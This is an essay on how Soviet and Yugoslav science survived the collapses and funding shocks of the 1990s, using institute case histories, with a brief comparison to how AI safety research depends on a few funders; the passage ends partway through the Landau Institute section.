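# How Research Communities Survive State Collapse and Funding Shocks, with Lessons for AI Safety

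## Background: Soviet and Yugoslav science before 1991, and what counts as survival

The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had both built large scientific systems over decades before they broke up at the start of the 1990s. Within a few years, Soviet science had lost most of its funding, and many scientists in both countries had left their laboratories. Some institutes and fields kept working through the decade, while others of similar standing fell apart. The two breakups are therefore useful cases for studying how a research community, meaning the people, institutions, training and shared methods that sustain a field, survives the sudden loss of its funder. Much of what happened after 1991 followed from how the two states had organised science before then.

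### The Soviet system

Soviet science was among the largest in the world by headcount. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) cites an estimate that the USSR and Eastern Europe had 26.6% of the world's scientists and engineers in 1988, against 25.4% in North America and 16.7% in Western Europe. That covers the whole Eastern bloc, so it doesn't settle whether the USSR alone had more than the United States. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) gives 1.7 million Soviet specialists with higher education in research and development (R&D) in 1990 and 950,000 American researchers in 1989, but these are hard to compare because the American figure counts full-time equivalents and the Soviet one counts people.

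Soviet science was large partly because planners wanted it to be. In his polemic *How to rebuild Russian science*, the Russian physicist Letokhov (1999) argues that planners expected more scientists to produce more discoveries, and that many people of average ability joined for the perks. A doctorate, for instance, entitled the holder's family to ten extra square metres of living space.

Dezhina and Graham describe three separate hierarchies, which they call pyramids, each with its own institutes and its own chain of command. Their figures for about 1990 are these:

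| Pyramid | Institutions | Researchers | Share of R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and other higher education | 789 | 311,000 | 6.8% |
| Academies of sciences | 1,246 | 210,000 | 12.6% |
| Industrial and defence ministries | 5,938 | 1,148,000 | 80.6% |

The Academy of Sciences was small compared with the ministries, but it carried out 64% of all basic research in 1990. It was both a learned society and an employer. According to *Russian Applied Research and Development* (Gokhberg, Peck and Gács, 1997), its members, who were elected for life, chose a governing Presidium, which divided the money among the institutes and reviewed their research plans.

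Universities mainly taught. They had nearly a fifth of the country's researchers but under 7% of the money, so a university researcher had, on average, little more than a third of the support of a colleague in the Academy. Letokhov writes that the institutes drew so much talent from the universities that the state had to found a special institute outside Moscow after the Second World War to train physicists. With some exceptions, including a few elite universities, the people who knew how to do research and the people who had the students mostly worked in different buildings under different bosses.

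Money came down the pyramids as block grants, which each institute's leaders divided without competition between projects. Dezhina and Graham put the state budget's share of science funding at about 97% at the end of the 1980s. Gokhberg and colleagues reach about the same total for 1990 by adding 79.4% from the budget to 18% from other centralised funds, with the other 2.6% coming from enterprises and the institutes themselves. Individual researchers could not apply for grants or fellowships, and there was no system of peer review. In *Science in the New Russia*, a 2003 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Graham thinks this worked well enough where the directors were gifted, as in theoretical physics and mathematics, and badly where they were not, as in biology for much of the Soviet period. An institute's funding also depended on its size, so a director gained nothing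 by closing an unproductive line of work.

Reformers under Mikhail Gorbachev tried to loosen this system in 1988 and 1989 by letting institutes sell research to enterprises under contract. The institutes raised their prices, took on short, easy jobs, often resold work they had already done, and neglected basic research. So when the Soviet state stopped paying, researchers had almost no other sources of funding and little experience seeking them.

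Sources agree that Soviet science put the military first, but they differ on how much it received. Dezhina and Graham, citing Boris Saltykov, Russia's science minister from 1991 to 1996, say that it took about 75% of all resources. Gokhberg and colleagues put defence at about 40% of R&D spending in 1990. The figures probably differ because they define defence research differently. The higher one seems to include everything done at institutes tied to defence, and the lower one only work for military ends. Either way, a large part of Soviet science was secret, and about 60 closed settlements, with over 3 million people in total, depended on defence and nuclear research.

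Secrecy and politics also cut scientists off from the West. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, report that the authorities opened letters between Soviet and American mathematicians, and that authors needed special permission to publish abroad. In 1936 the mathematician Nikolai Luzin became the target of a political campaign, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals. Soviet and Western mathematicians then grew apart until they specialised in quite different problems. Ganguli notes that scientists could order copies of Western articles through Moscow, but these came late and were often censored.

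Isolation was partial and varied by field. Scientists had substantial contact with colleagues in other communist countries. Particle physicists also had official links with Western laboratories, through government agreements or the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow (Shiltsev, 2025, *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists*).

The location of Soviet research mattered a great deal once the country split. Russia had 75% of Soviet R&D spending, about five times the share of second-placed Ukraine, while Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan had no more than 0.2%. Many institutes served all fifteen republics, and some important facilities, such as the space-launch site at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, lay outside Russia.

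### The Yugoslav system

Yugoslavia was also a one-party socialist state with largely publicly funded science, but its leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948 and afterwards dealt with both blocs. *Physics in the former Yugoslavia* (Tatalović and Jarić Dauenhauer, 2019) describes how Tito spent $35 million between 1948 and 1953 on three nuclear institutes (the Boris Kidrič Institute at Vinča near Belgrade, the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana and the Ruđer Bošković Institute in Zagreb), partly to develop a bomb, which Yugoslavia never built. The institutes soon expanded well beyond nuclear work, and by 1962 Zagreb had the fourth most powerful particle accelerator in Europe. Yugoslavia as a whole invested around 1.5% of its GDP in R&D.

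Yugoslavia sent many young physicists to the USSR and the United States for training. From 1952 others trained and worked at Norway's nuclear research institute at Kjeller, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Former Yugoslavia Nuclear Overview*. Yugoslavia was also one of the twelve founders of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1954. It left in 1961 because it could not easily pay the fees, and returned the next year as an observer. A physicist in Zagreb in 1985 could therefore have foreign colleagues and co-authors in a way that most Soviet scientists could not.

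Yugoslav science, though, was already divided before the war. Kutlača and Semenčenko (2018), in *A Critical Review of the Development of the Research and Innovation Policy Practice*, show that the federal government at first ran and financed the nuclear institutes alone, but that science policy and funding passed entirely to the republics and autonomous provinces in 1971. From the mid-1970s, the funding bodies in the republics and provinces set aside less than 3% of their resources for joint projects, which was less than the sum in a fund that Yugoslavia shared with the United States.

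Money was also running short before the breakup. The economic crisis began in the late 1970s, when the number of universities had more than doubled. *The economic role of higher education, science, and technology* (2025) describes the resulting dispute, in which critics accused the universities of producing graduates nobody would employ. By the 1980s the country struggled to pay even the interest on its foreign loans.

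### The two breakups

In August 1991 army and police officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. The leaders of the Soviet Academy kept silent during the coup, which discredited them with reformers. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991, and so did the central budget that had paid for its science.

Yugoslavia broke up over a longer period. Slovenia and Croatia seceded on 25 June 1991, and Slovenia's war lasted ten days. Bosnia and Herzegovina seceded on 3 March 1992, and its war, the bloodiest of the breakup, ended with the Dayton Agreement of 1995. The Kosovo war lasted from February 1998 to June 1999 and included NATO airstrikes on Serbia.

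Soviet scientists went through one economic collapse, and most of them did so without war. The Yugoslav republics faced war, sanctions and a failing economy at the same time, in varying degrees from place to place, so it is harder to tell how much damage the loss of money alone did there.

### Money, people and know-how

A funding shock is a sudden, large and unplanned loss of research money. Russia's science budget, by Graham's estimate, fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. The definition includes "unplanned" because a planned cut can do less harm than an unplanned one of the same size. Letokhov thought that if the Academy had cut its scientists by two-thirds in a controlled way, the rest could have earned three times as much. Instead, people left as they found other work, and he suspected that the best went first because they found it most easily.

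Researchers can leave in two ways, which the literature often conflates. Exit from science means leaving research work, whether or not the person leaves the country. Brain drain means the emigration of trained researchers. Dezhina and Graham use "brain drain" for both, calling exit from science internal and emigration external, but they also quote an estimate that ten scientists left science at home for every one who emigrated. Shiltsev's rough figures for the 1990s and 2000s give the same ratio, with about half of Russia's researchers leaving the profession and about 5% emigrating for good. The categories overlap, since a physicist who emigrates and then works outside science has done both.

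Tacit knowledge is know-how that written instructions do not fully convey and that people usually learn through direct contact. A published paper may give the temperature at which to grow a crystal but leave out the small habits that keep it from cracking. Gokhberg and colleagues argue that research losses cost more to repair than losses elsewhere in the economy, because disbanded teams are hard to reassemble and unused expertise is hard to regain. They offer this as a judgement and do not measure it.

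### Four senses of survival

The claim that Russian science survived may mean that the institutes still exist, that the people still do research, that papers still appear, or that someone can still practice and teach the skills. Some of these can be true while others are false, and each has its own kind of evidence.

Institutes are the easiest part of a research community to count and the slowest to disappear. In Russia in the 1990s, the number of research organisations fell much more slowly than either funding or staff. Counting people is harder, because those on the payroll may do little research. Dezhina and Graham mention "ghost members", who stayed on an institute's staff list while earning their living elsewhere, and report an estimate that only about a tenth of researchers worked full time in science. The estimate is anecdotal, but it suggests how far official headcounts might overstate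 the amount of research being done.

Papers are better evidence of work, but they lag behind it, so an article from 1993 may rest on measurements from 1989. The physicist Zhores Alferov won a Nobel Prize in 2000, in the first year of Russia's recovery, for research some twenty years old. Publication counts also miss most of the work of the defence institutes, where secrecy kept results out of the journals. Publications are an unreliable guide to skills too, because a laboratory can keep publishing old data for years after the last person who could run its equipment has left. A skill may also survive in Illinois or Hamburg but be lost to the institute where it developed.

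Imagine a physics institute near Moscow in 1996, a composite of real ones described by Dezhina and Graham and by the National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996). The director has let two floors to trading companies to help pay the utility bills. The staff list has 1,200 names, half as many as in 1991, and some of those people no longer come to work. The scientists who do come in are over 50 on average. Of the nine who used to build particle detectors together, two are abroad, five have gone into business, and two remain, with no students and no money for parts. The institute has survived on any official register, but its detector group has not. If the budget came back tomorrow, the director could hire nine physicists and still not have the group back.

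An institute that has lost its researchers still has some value because researchers can later return to it. About 40 came back to the Institute of Physics in Belgrade in the decade before 2019, according to Tatalović and Jarić Dauenhauer.

A research community can also survive without staying the same size. Gokhberg and colleagues say that only part of the Soviet system could or should be saved, and the National Research Council cites an estimate that Russia could afford 350,000 to 400,000 researchers, far fewer than it had even after the first years of losses. A community that shrinks by half but can still train newcomers has arguably done better than one that keeps every building while its researchers grow old. Teaching skills is therefore the most demanding of the four tests, and also the one with the thinnest evidence.

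### Why the question arises for AI safety research

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangers and preventing severe harm from them. The field has high funder concentration, meaning that much of its money comes from a few sources, in this case a few funders and a few AI companies. As in Soviet science, a single decision by a funder, or a turn in politics, could end many groups at once. The resemblance is otherwise loose. The field is tiny by comparison, and its researchers mostly work in the open and can move between countries. They also have well-paid jobs close at hand in the same industry, which a Russian physicist in 1992 usually lacked. Those jobs protect the researchers but make it easier for them to leave the field. AI safety research could also survive in one sense but not in another. A company might keep a team called "safety" after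 its members had moved to product work, and academics might go on publishing after they had lost access to the most capable models, while the people who knew how to test those models worked on something else.

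## Russian science after 1991: budgets, staff and institutes

Russian science lost most of its income within about a year of the Soviet budget's disappearance. Gokhberg (1994) reports in *Basic Research in Russia* that nominal R&D spending rose from 13.1 billion rubles in 1990 to 140.6 billion in 1992, but after adjustment for inflation, the 1992 figure was 27.6% of the 1990 one. Real spending on basic research fell further, to a fifth of its 1989 level by 1992.

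Federal money for civilian science went on shrinking, with one brief rally, until 1998. Dezhina and Graham give these official figures:

| Year | Civilian science, % of GNP | Civilian science, % of federal budget | R&D staff (1990 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.03 | 7.43 | 86.3 |
| 1992 | 0.54 | 2.62 | 78.9 |
| 1993 | 0.49 | 3.11 | 67.7 |
| 1995 | 0.36 | 1.99 | 54.6 |
| 1997 | 0.43 | 2.47 | 48.1 |
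| 1998 | 0.28 | 1.58 | 44.0 |
| 1999 | 0.32 | 2.15 | 44.9 |

The economy was also shrinking, so spending as a share of GNP understates the fall. Dezhina and Graham estimate that federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold from 1990, and civilian spending from all sources about threefold. Graham later gave a figure of tenfold, which may include military research, though he does not say so. The fivefold figure has better support and fits the account in Graham and Dezhina's book *Science in the New Russia* (2008). In *Russian Science Odyssey*, a review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Mark Johnson writes that state funding fell in some cases to as little as 20% of former budgets.

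### Inflation, late pay and what laboratories lost first

Inflation raised laboratories' costs unevenly. By Gokhberg's figures, some instruments and materials cost 30 to 50 times as much in 1992 as in 1990, and fuel and energy prices rose as much as 80-fold in 1992 alone. Institutes had to heat their buildings and wanted to pay their staff, so directors cut almost everything else.

The government also paid late, or not at all. *The decline and fall of Russian science* (Clarke, 1993) reported that scientists at Arzamas-16, a closed city that made nuclear weapons, were due to strike in June 1993, partly over two-month delays in their pay. If prices rise by 20% a month, a salary that arrives two months late buys about 30% less than it would have bought on time. Research funding also went unpaid. Times Higher Education's *Russians count brains drained* reported in the 1990s that a third of one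 year's state money for the Academy of Medical Sciences had never arrived, which disrupted work on new medicines. A federal programme to join university teaching with Academy research got 44% of what the government had promised it.

Spending on equipment and supplies fell first. Instruments accounted for 23.3% of the Academy of Sciences' current spending in 1989 and 6.5% in 1992. Gokhberg cites a survey in which Academy institutes received about a tenth as much equipment in 1992 as before, at constant prices, and a twenty-fifth of the chemical reagents and other materials. By April 1992, some institutes were getting an eighth as many scientific journals as at the start of 1990. Theorists could keep working through much of this, but biochemists could not work without reagents. At the end of 1993, about ten Academy institutes announced that they wanted to stop work completely.

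Technicians and support staff went next. Gokhberg's figures for the Academy, in thousands, show how selectively it shrank:

| | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 83.8 | 77.6 | −7% |
| of whom with advanced degrees | 31.6 | 35.4 | +12% |
| Technicians | 9.7 | 7.6 | −22% |
| Support staff | 59.0 | 43.3 | −27% |

The Academy's staff became better qualified on paper, but its scientists had fewer people to run and mend ageing equipment, which Gokhberg thinks made them less effective.

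### Why the Academy kept its institutes and staff

The Academy kept a far larger share of its researchers than the rest of the system. By 1993 it had lost 6.5% of its 1991 researchers, compared with 31% in industrial research and 35.2% in higher education, according to Russian government estimates that Ganguli takes from Graham and Dezhina's book. The industrial institutes had lost their main customers, since the state was cutting military research and enterprises had stopped ordering long-term work. Universities had always had little research money, and demand for their applied work was also falling.

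The Academy's record was partly the result of policy, starting with a merger. In late 1991 there was a rival Russian Academy of Sciences, with many members from outside Moscow and St Petersburg. Its first press releases described a learned society that would run no laboratories and pay its members nothing. Under that model, the institutes would have needed another home, perhaps in the universities or in a separate research organisation like France's CNRS. Saltykov, the science minister, wanted stronger universities, but he and his team opposed scrapping the old system before a new one existed, and the Academy's leaders agreed. They merged the two bodies. The old Academy had about 750 full and corresponding members and the rival had 147, and the merged Academy took over all the institutes.

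Soviet custom made institute directors responsible for their employees' welfare. In the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), American experts who had visited the institutes gave this as one reason many directors had not cut staff. The Academy also had influence through its members, who included ministers, members of parliament and the heads of its biggest institutes. Gokhberg describes them as a network that could sway political decisions. The ministry had no plan for growth that might have justified painful cuts. In early 1993 its first deputy minister, Andrei Fonotov, told The Christian Science Monitor in *Russian Science Hit By Talent Flight* that the government was "struggling just to preserve the scientific complex".

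The Academy seldom dismissed researchers. Of those who left, 85.8% went by choice, 7.6% retired and 6.6% were laid off. Its losses therefore depended mostly on who chose to leave, and these were rarely the people a planner would have cut. Half of those who left in 1991 and 1992 were under 40. Several directors told the National Research Council's experts that they had lost many of their best people to business.

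### What the policy did to pay and age

Institutes kept most of their staff but paid them little. Average pay in the science sector fell from 118.6% of the average for the whole economy in 1990 to 70.9% in 1992 and 64.8% in 1993. Staff coped by taking second jobs. Surveys by Russia's Centre for Science Research and Statistics found that about 35% of Academy researchers worked part-time for private firms in 1992 and 45% in 1993. Directors helped by granting long unpaid leave or moving people to part-time posts. The arrangement was popular, and nearly 85% of Academy researchers planned to stay, but Gokhberg notes that it reduced the amount and quality of their research. The 6.5% loss also understates the decline, because people who held a post but did most of their work elsewhere still counted as staff.

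The age structure deteriorated more slowly. The Academy took on 3,300 graduates in 1989 and 1,100 in 1992. Researchers under 30 earned 73% of the average salary. Academy statistics reprinted in the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) show that between 1991 and 2001 the number of researchers with the highest degree, doctor of science, rose from 7,976 to 9,307, while the number with no advanced degree fell from 27,651 to 17,998. The average age of doctors of science rose from 55 in 1991 to 58 in 2000.

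Recruitment had recovered by then, with 2,273 graduates recruited in 2001, more than in 1991. But the new recruits could not replace the middle generation of scientists lost in the 1990s. *Doing Science in Uncertain Times* (Gelfand 2004) describes many laboratories as consisting of elderly chiefs and graduate students who planned to leave as soon as they had their degrees. Gelfand thought the missing generation had interrupted both teaching and the upkeep of scientific traditions. That is a serious loss for tacit knowledge, because students usually learn the practical craft from someone a few years ahead of them.

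### The arrival of competitive grants

The idea of funding Russian science through a foundation modelled on the US National Science Foundation dated from Gorbachev's time, but scientists, the government and the Academy disagreed over who should control it. The Union of Scientists, which drew members from the Academy, the universities and industry, wanted a body that was independent of both the government and the Academy's Presidium and gave grants to individuals. The government insisted on the final say over federal money, while the Academy's leaders wanted the Presidium or its representatives in charge. Russian delegations went to Washington in 1991 and 1992 to see how American agencies worked, and the result was a compromise, the Russian Foundation for Basic Research. A sister foundation for the humanities followed in 1994.

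The Foundation for Basic Research used anonymous referees and let scientists apply without going through their directors. It was popular from the start, with 13,500 applications for 1994. Dezhina and Graham estimate that the two foundations together accounted for about 7% of government spending on civilian research around 2000, while the Academy's direct budget was four or five times that. A typical grant in 2001 was 80,000 rubles, about $2,800. The Academy's institutes also won 60% of the Foundation for Basic Research's grants.

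Foreign donors also supported Russian science, often by paying scientists or research teams directly. In 1992 the American Astronomical Society collected $55,000 from its members and awarded it to individual scientists by competition, and George Soros's far larger International Science Foundation announced its first competitions soon afterwards. Foreign sources supplied 16.9% of all Russian R&D spending in 1999. Vladimir Fortov, who had headed the Foundation for Basic Research, said in 1995 that about half of Russian basic science depended on foreign money, though this was his personal estimate.

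Surveys found 75% of working scientists in favour of the new system in 1993 and 1994, and 86% in 1995. Administrators had more to lose, because grants that went straight to teams reduced directors' power to divide the budget. Gokhberg reports that administrators resisted when the ministry cut the share of civil research money meant for maintaining institutes from 79.9% in 1991 to 57.3% in 1993 and moved the difference to priority programmes. Grants later came to include 15–20% in overheads for the host institute, a concession that probably softened the administrators' opposition. Nationalists and security agencies objected to the foreign money on other grounds, calling the foundations "hidden spy organizations". In 2001 the Presidium told institutes to watch their researchers' foreign contacts more closely, and Soros briefly considered leaving Russia before the Presidium issued a milder version.

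### Choosing first or preserving first

Reformers wanted to pick the strongest groups and pay them properly. Gelfand makes the clearest case for this by describing what happened without selection. Block funding, he writes, was spread thinly over hundreds of laboratories, most of them barely functioning. A laboratory without modern instruments could not publish in the best journals, and without such papers it could not win a large grant. Small grants did not help, because the rules forbade researchers to pool them to buy an expensive machine. Yet he thought the 2004 science budget, about $1.6 billion, could adequately support the groups that were actually working.

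According to Gokhberg's figures, pay and social charges took 55.1% of the Academy's current spending in 1992. If the Academy had selected which staff to keep and dismissed a third, at average pay, it would have freed about 18% of that spending. That would have been enough to restore the share spent on instruments to its 1989 level, though total spending was much smaller. This rough estimate ignores severance costs, and the Academy would have had to make the cuts during an economic collapse.

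The case for preserving research teams before selecting among them was that a team that breaks up is hard to reassemble, and in 1992 nobody knew how long the crisis would last. Almost a quarter of Academy researchers were sure that their institutes would do well and thought the difficulties temporary. Russia also had no habit of peer review, so in practice the directors and officials who had run the old system would have done the selecting. When the ministry tried to select, it spread its priority money over so many programmes that, by Gokhberg's estimate, the share going to each of the main ones fell to about a tenth of its 1989–90 level.

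Gelfand replies that foreign experts could have judged, as they had for Soros. That reply was hard to dismiss by 1994, because the Foundation for Basic Research had referees and a queue of applicants. Preserving first and selecting later was defensible in 1992. Putting off selection for the rest of the decade is harder to defend, because the people any sensible judge would have selected were leaving, and the institutes that were supposed to choose later had a weaker field each year. In *Patterns of Preservation, Restructuring and Survival*, Radosevic argues that policy was only part of the explanation. He attributes much of the pace of change to how preservation and restructuring interacted with the survival strategies of researchers and institutes.

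### Recovery after 1999

In 1999 the Russian government began to pay the Academy what it had promised, and in 2000 it paid 3.3% more than planned. The number of researchers in Russia rose for the first time since the breakup, though only by 0.8%. Government institutes and private enterprises accounted for the rise, while universities kept losing people. Defence had priority, and students in defence specialities were to receive stipends four times as large as other students'. President Vladimir Putin also wanted the two research foundations under closer "control", and in 2001 they had to register as government organisations.

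Oil revenue then made the recovery much larger. The Academy's state funding rose from 6.1 billion rubles in 2000 to 65 billion in 2012, not adjusted for inflation, with no major increase after 2008, according to Academy figures reported by The Moscow Times (2013). A scientist who started as a student intern in 2005 wrote in The Moscow Times (2023) that research was then more an exotic hobby than a profession, and that only professors and senior researchers could live on the pay. Ten years later, the scientist wrote, the pay was good enough to draw many trained people back into science.

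Funding restored salaries faster than it restored the system's standing. *Science system path-dependencies and their influences*, a 2016 study of Russian nanotechnology, reviews earlier comparisons in which Russia invested heavily in the field but got less out of it, in papers and patents, than other emerging economies did. The workforce did not recover either. Goble (2025), in *Number of Scientific Researchers in Russia in Decline Since 1991*, relays the view of two scholars at Moscow State University that the number of people in research has fallen continuously since the USSR broke up. The number rose slightly in 1999, but the long trend is downwards.

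### The Academy loses its institutes

The argument over the Academy's power, postponed by the 1991 merger, resumed in 2013. In June the government announced a reform that would merge the Academy with the academies of medicine and agriculture, and a source at the Academy said it had not been consulted. Thousands of scientists protested over the summer, as Doronina recounts in *Rebuffing RAS Reform*, and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law in September. It transferred the Academy's institutes and their property to a new Federal Agency of Scientific Organisations. The agency's confirmed list had 1,007 institutions, including all 20 that the Academy's president, Fortov, had asked to have back, according to The Moscow Times' *List of 1000 Scientific Institutions to Be Managed by New Agency Confirmed* (2014).

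Dezhina's *Russia's Academy of Sciences' Reform* (2014), a paper for the French research institute Ifri, concluded that the reform appeared to aim at abolishing the existing way of governing basic science, with no clear long-term strategy to replace it. The economist Konstantin Sonin was more hopeful in *A Chance for Progress in Russian Science* (2013). He thought the forced merger of the academies was the strangest part of the plan, but he expected the reform to bring real change unless the Presidium won control of the new agency. In a few months, the state had imposed what the reformers of 1991 had hoped to do for scientific reasons. The reform dealt with who owned the laboratories but left open how to choose between them.

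### Isolation since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cut many of the foreign ties that had helped Russian science through the 1990s. Bilateral research programmes active in January 2022 ended almost at once, according to *Russian dilemma for global arctic science* (2024), and Arctic research, which depends on access to Russian territory, suffered particularly. In 2023 Valentin Parmon, a vice-president of the Academy, said that Russian science had lost 50,000 people in five years and needed roughly three times as much state funding, The Moscow Times (2023) reported.

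Policy has moved back towards central direction. A new national strategy, which Putin signed in February 2024, uses the term "mobilization" and makes Russia's own needs the first aim of research. Dezhina notes in the Gaidar Institute's *The state of science and innovation* (2025) that the strategy omits the 2016 version's clause on freedom of scientific creativity. It still protects basic research in principle, and it sets a target of raising R&D spending from 0.96% of GDP in 2023 to 2% by 2035.

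Russian spending on civilian science fell from 0.58% of GDP in 2013 to 0.47% in 2021 and about 0.36% in 2024–25, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia's Scientific Decline Has Hit Rock Bottom* (2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing a decline, but independent reporting also describes cuts. In July 2026 the government sharply cut several of Putin's flagship technology projects as military spending reached a record, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slashes Funding for Putin's Technology Projects as Budget Strains Mount* (2026). In August The Moscow Times reported that federal funding for civilian research had fallen in real terms and that Putin was urging companies to become direct customers for it. If the Ukrainian figure is right, civilian science now has about the same share of GDP as in 1995, although the economy is much larger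 and the 1995 and recent figures may not count the same things.

Reformers once proposed competitive grants as a way to spend more on the best research, but the grants now serve to preserve some research while total funding shrinks. In October 2026 the political scientist Aleksei Filimonov described grants from the state's Russian Science Foundation as the main means of preserving basic research, with 20 to 30 million rubles a year for a world-class laboratory and 4 to 7 million for a single group. The Academy was asking for spending on basic research to rise from 0.25% of GDP in 2027 to 0.4% by 2030.

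### Would a different policy have done better?

It is clear that equipment purchases collapsed before research staff numbers did, and that the ministry and the Academy's leaders deliberately chose gradual change, for reasons that were partly scientific and partly self-interested. It is harder to tell whether that choice saved Russian science, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Russia had closed half its institutes in 1992. The industrial institutes and universities are poor comparisons. They lost proportionally five times as many researchers as the Academy, but they had also lost their customers or never had much money, and they would probably have shrunk faster than the Academy under any policy.

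Dezhina and Graham confidently concluded from the decade that science is "more like a hardy weed than a fragile blossom". They also call foreign support essential to its survival. The two claims are in tension, and nobody could observe how Russian science would have fared without the foreign money. Comparing institutes that faced the same collapse under the same ministry, but had different directors, equipment and foreign contacts, gives slightly better evidence of how hardy it was.

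## Why some institutes and fields held on: case histories compared

Five institutes with well-recorded histories lost the Soviet state as their funder in 1991. The Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk kept its particle accelerators running by building parts for accelerators elsewhere. The Eliava Institute in Tbilisi, which studies viruses that kill bacteria, lost its factory but saved its collection. The Landau Institute for Theoretical Physics, near Moscow, lost about half its scientists to posts abroad but kept training students. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna had several governments as members. The Institute for High Energy Physics at Protvino, south of Moscow, had more foreign ties than most, yet it never finished the large accelerator it was building.

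An institute may have survived because it needed little equipment, had foreign partners before the crisis, had something to sell, owned a collection or instrument that outsiders valued, or had a strong line of teachers and students. Most survivors had several of these advantages at once, so the exceptions are more useful for working out which ones mattered.

### The Budker Institute

In 1966 Gersh Budker, the institute's founder, got unusual permission from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, for the institute to sign contracts without basing prices on costs calculated in advance. This let the institute make money. In Science First Hand's *BINP grew in a forest, like a mushroom*, Alexander Skrinsky, Budker's successor as director, recalls that scientists elsewhere first laughed at the idea of earning money in Russia and then complained that they weren't allowed to do the same.

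The institute therefore had 25 years' practice with contracts when the Soviet budget disappeared. In one post-Soviet year, according to Science First Hand's *Knights of the round table*, basic state financing supplied only 22–23% of its budget. The institute earned the rest, about 80% of it abroad, so foreign customers would have supplied roughly three-fifths of its income. Most of the earnings came from contracts to supply research projects with hardware, electronics and optics. Skrinsky also said in a mid-1990s talk, *Accelerator Activities at Budker Institute of Nuclear Physics*, that projects abroad brought in more than all domestic sources.

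The largest of these projects was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Russian physicists wanted to take part, but their government could not match the contributions of over $100 million that other countries made. Skrinsky proposed that Russian institutes make equipment worth $150 million at world prices and charge $100 million for it, half from CERN and half from the Russian government. CERN would get equipment worth $100 million more than it paid, and Russia would spend $50 million, all of it at its own institutes. The scheme worked only because Russian costs were far below Western ones, partly because scientists' pay had collapsed. Skrinsky needed two years to win people over. Some of CERN's European members asked, reasonably, why their own industries couldn't have the work.

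The Budker Institute built 360 of the magnets that bend the beam on its way into the collider and 180 of those that focus it, and its deliveries totaled about 5,000 tons. It also became nearly the only maker of superconducting wigglers, magnets that shake a beam of electrons so that it gives off more intense X-rays. Kulipanov (2017), in *Akademgorodok*, counts more than 20 in use from Australia to Brazil. The institute's engineers do everything from design to on-site assembly, so each order gave the whole team practice, while elsewhere in the Academy technicians had been among the first staff to go.

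The institute also kept its own machines, though some were out of date. Skrinsky and Shatunov reported in *Accelerator Activities at Budker Institute for Nuclear Physics* that it was running two colliders in 1998 and planning more. It opened the first line of a free-electron laser in 2003. But well into the 2010s, its X-ray work still relied on storage rings from 1972 and the early 1980s, which its own physicists thought too dim. Building machines for other laboratories may have slowed work on its own.

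Nearly all of this account comes from people who ran the institute. The magnets are easy to verify because CERN uses them, but Skrinsky's belief that the staff came through as a solid team is much harder to check.

### The Eliava Institute

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect and kill bacteria, and Soviet doctors used them against dysentery and infected wounds. In the 1980s the Eliava Institute in Tbilisi made two tons of phage products twice a week, with 80% going to the Soviet military, according to Evergreen State College's *The Eliava Institute, Tbilisi, Georgia*. Roughly 800 people worked there, 120 of them in research, according to the institute's *About us* page. The institute lost the military's orders when the Soviet Union broke up.

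Mzia Kutateladze, the institute's director, recalls in JAMnews' *When antibiotics fail* that Eduard Shevardnadze, Georgia's leader, came to the institute in the early 1990s and said the country could no longer afford it. Private owners bought the production side at a very low price, while the state kept the research side. The institute thus lost much of the business that might have supported it.

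The Eliava Institute's core scientists kept making phages in their own laboratories for local hospitals, and for the army during the fighting in Abkhazia in 1992. Häusler (2018), in *Phages Make for Jolly Good Stories*, describes broken equipment, cracked floors and very low pay. A reporter who visited Georgia for Hayadan's *Will bacteriophages replace antibiotics* (2000) found daily power cuts, and a hospital ward where newborn babies were still receiving phages. Local demand gave the scientists a reason to maintain the collection even when it brought in little money. Bacteria evolve defences, so without staff to find new phages or adapt old ones, the stored samples would soon have lost much of their medical use. The collection now has over 1,000 phages and more than 12,000 bacterial specimens, according to the institute's *Bacterial strain and phage collection*.

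Kutateladze says the institute would not have survived the 1990s without foreign money. Some of it came from Western scientists who wanted to work on the phages. The International Science and Technology Center and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency also gave money, but to keep weapons skills from spreading. One of the institute's laboratories works mainly on anthrax.

Selling phages abroad was harder. A 1996 magazine article attracted a Canadian financier, who made a deal with some of the researchers. The American start-up that followed soon pulled out, reportedly because it feared that conditions in Georgia would hurt the future drug's reputation. The researchers felt cheated, and the contract caused conflict between groups within the institute. The first foreign patient did not arrive until 2000, nine years after the army's orders stopped. Patients have since come from 84 countries,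 although the evidence that phages work still does not meet modern trial standards.

The Georgian phage collection was rare because the Soviet Union had been isolated. In *An Alternative Cure*, Myelnikov (2018) shows that phage therapy took root in Soviet institutes that combined research with mass production, and that it gained the trust of doctors and the army during the Second World War. Western doctors abandoned it in the 1940s, but because of the Cold War their criticism had little effect in the USSR. With closer foreign ties, the Georgian work might have ended decades before anyone wanted to rescue it.

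### The Landau Institute

The Landau Institute started small. Its founder, Isaak Khalatnikov, asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for 75 people. An official used to institutes of thousands relented when Khalatnikov described it as fifteen sections of five. Igor Kolokolov, then the acting director, told this story in *Theorists in the Fourth Generation* (2019), an interview with the Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant. In *Paradise Lost*, Migdal remembers working at home all week, sometimes with two students who practically lived in his small flat, and going to the institute on Fridays for the seminar. The equipment he mentions is a shabby blackboard and bad chalk.

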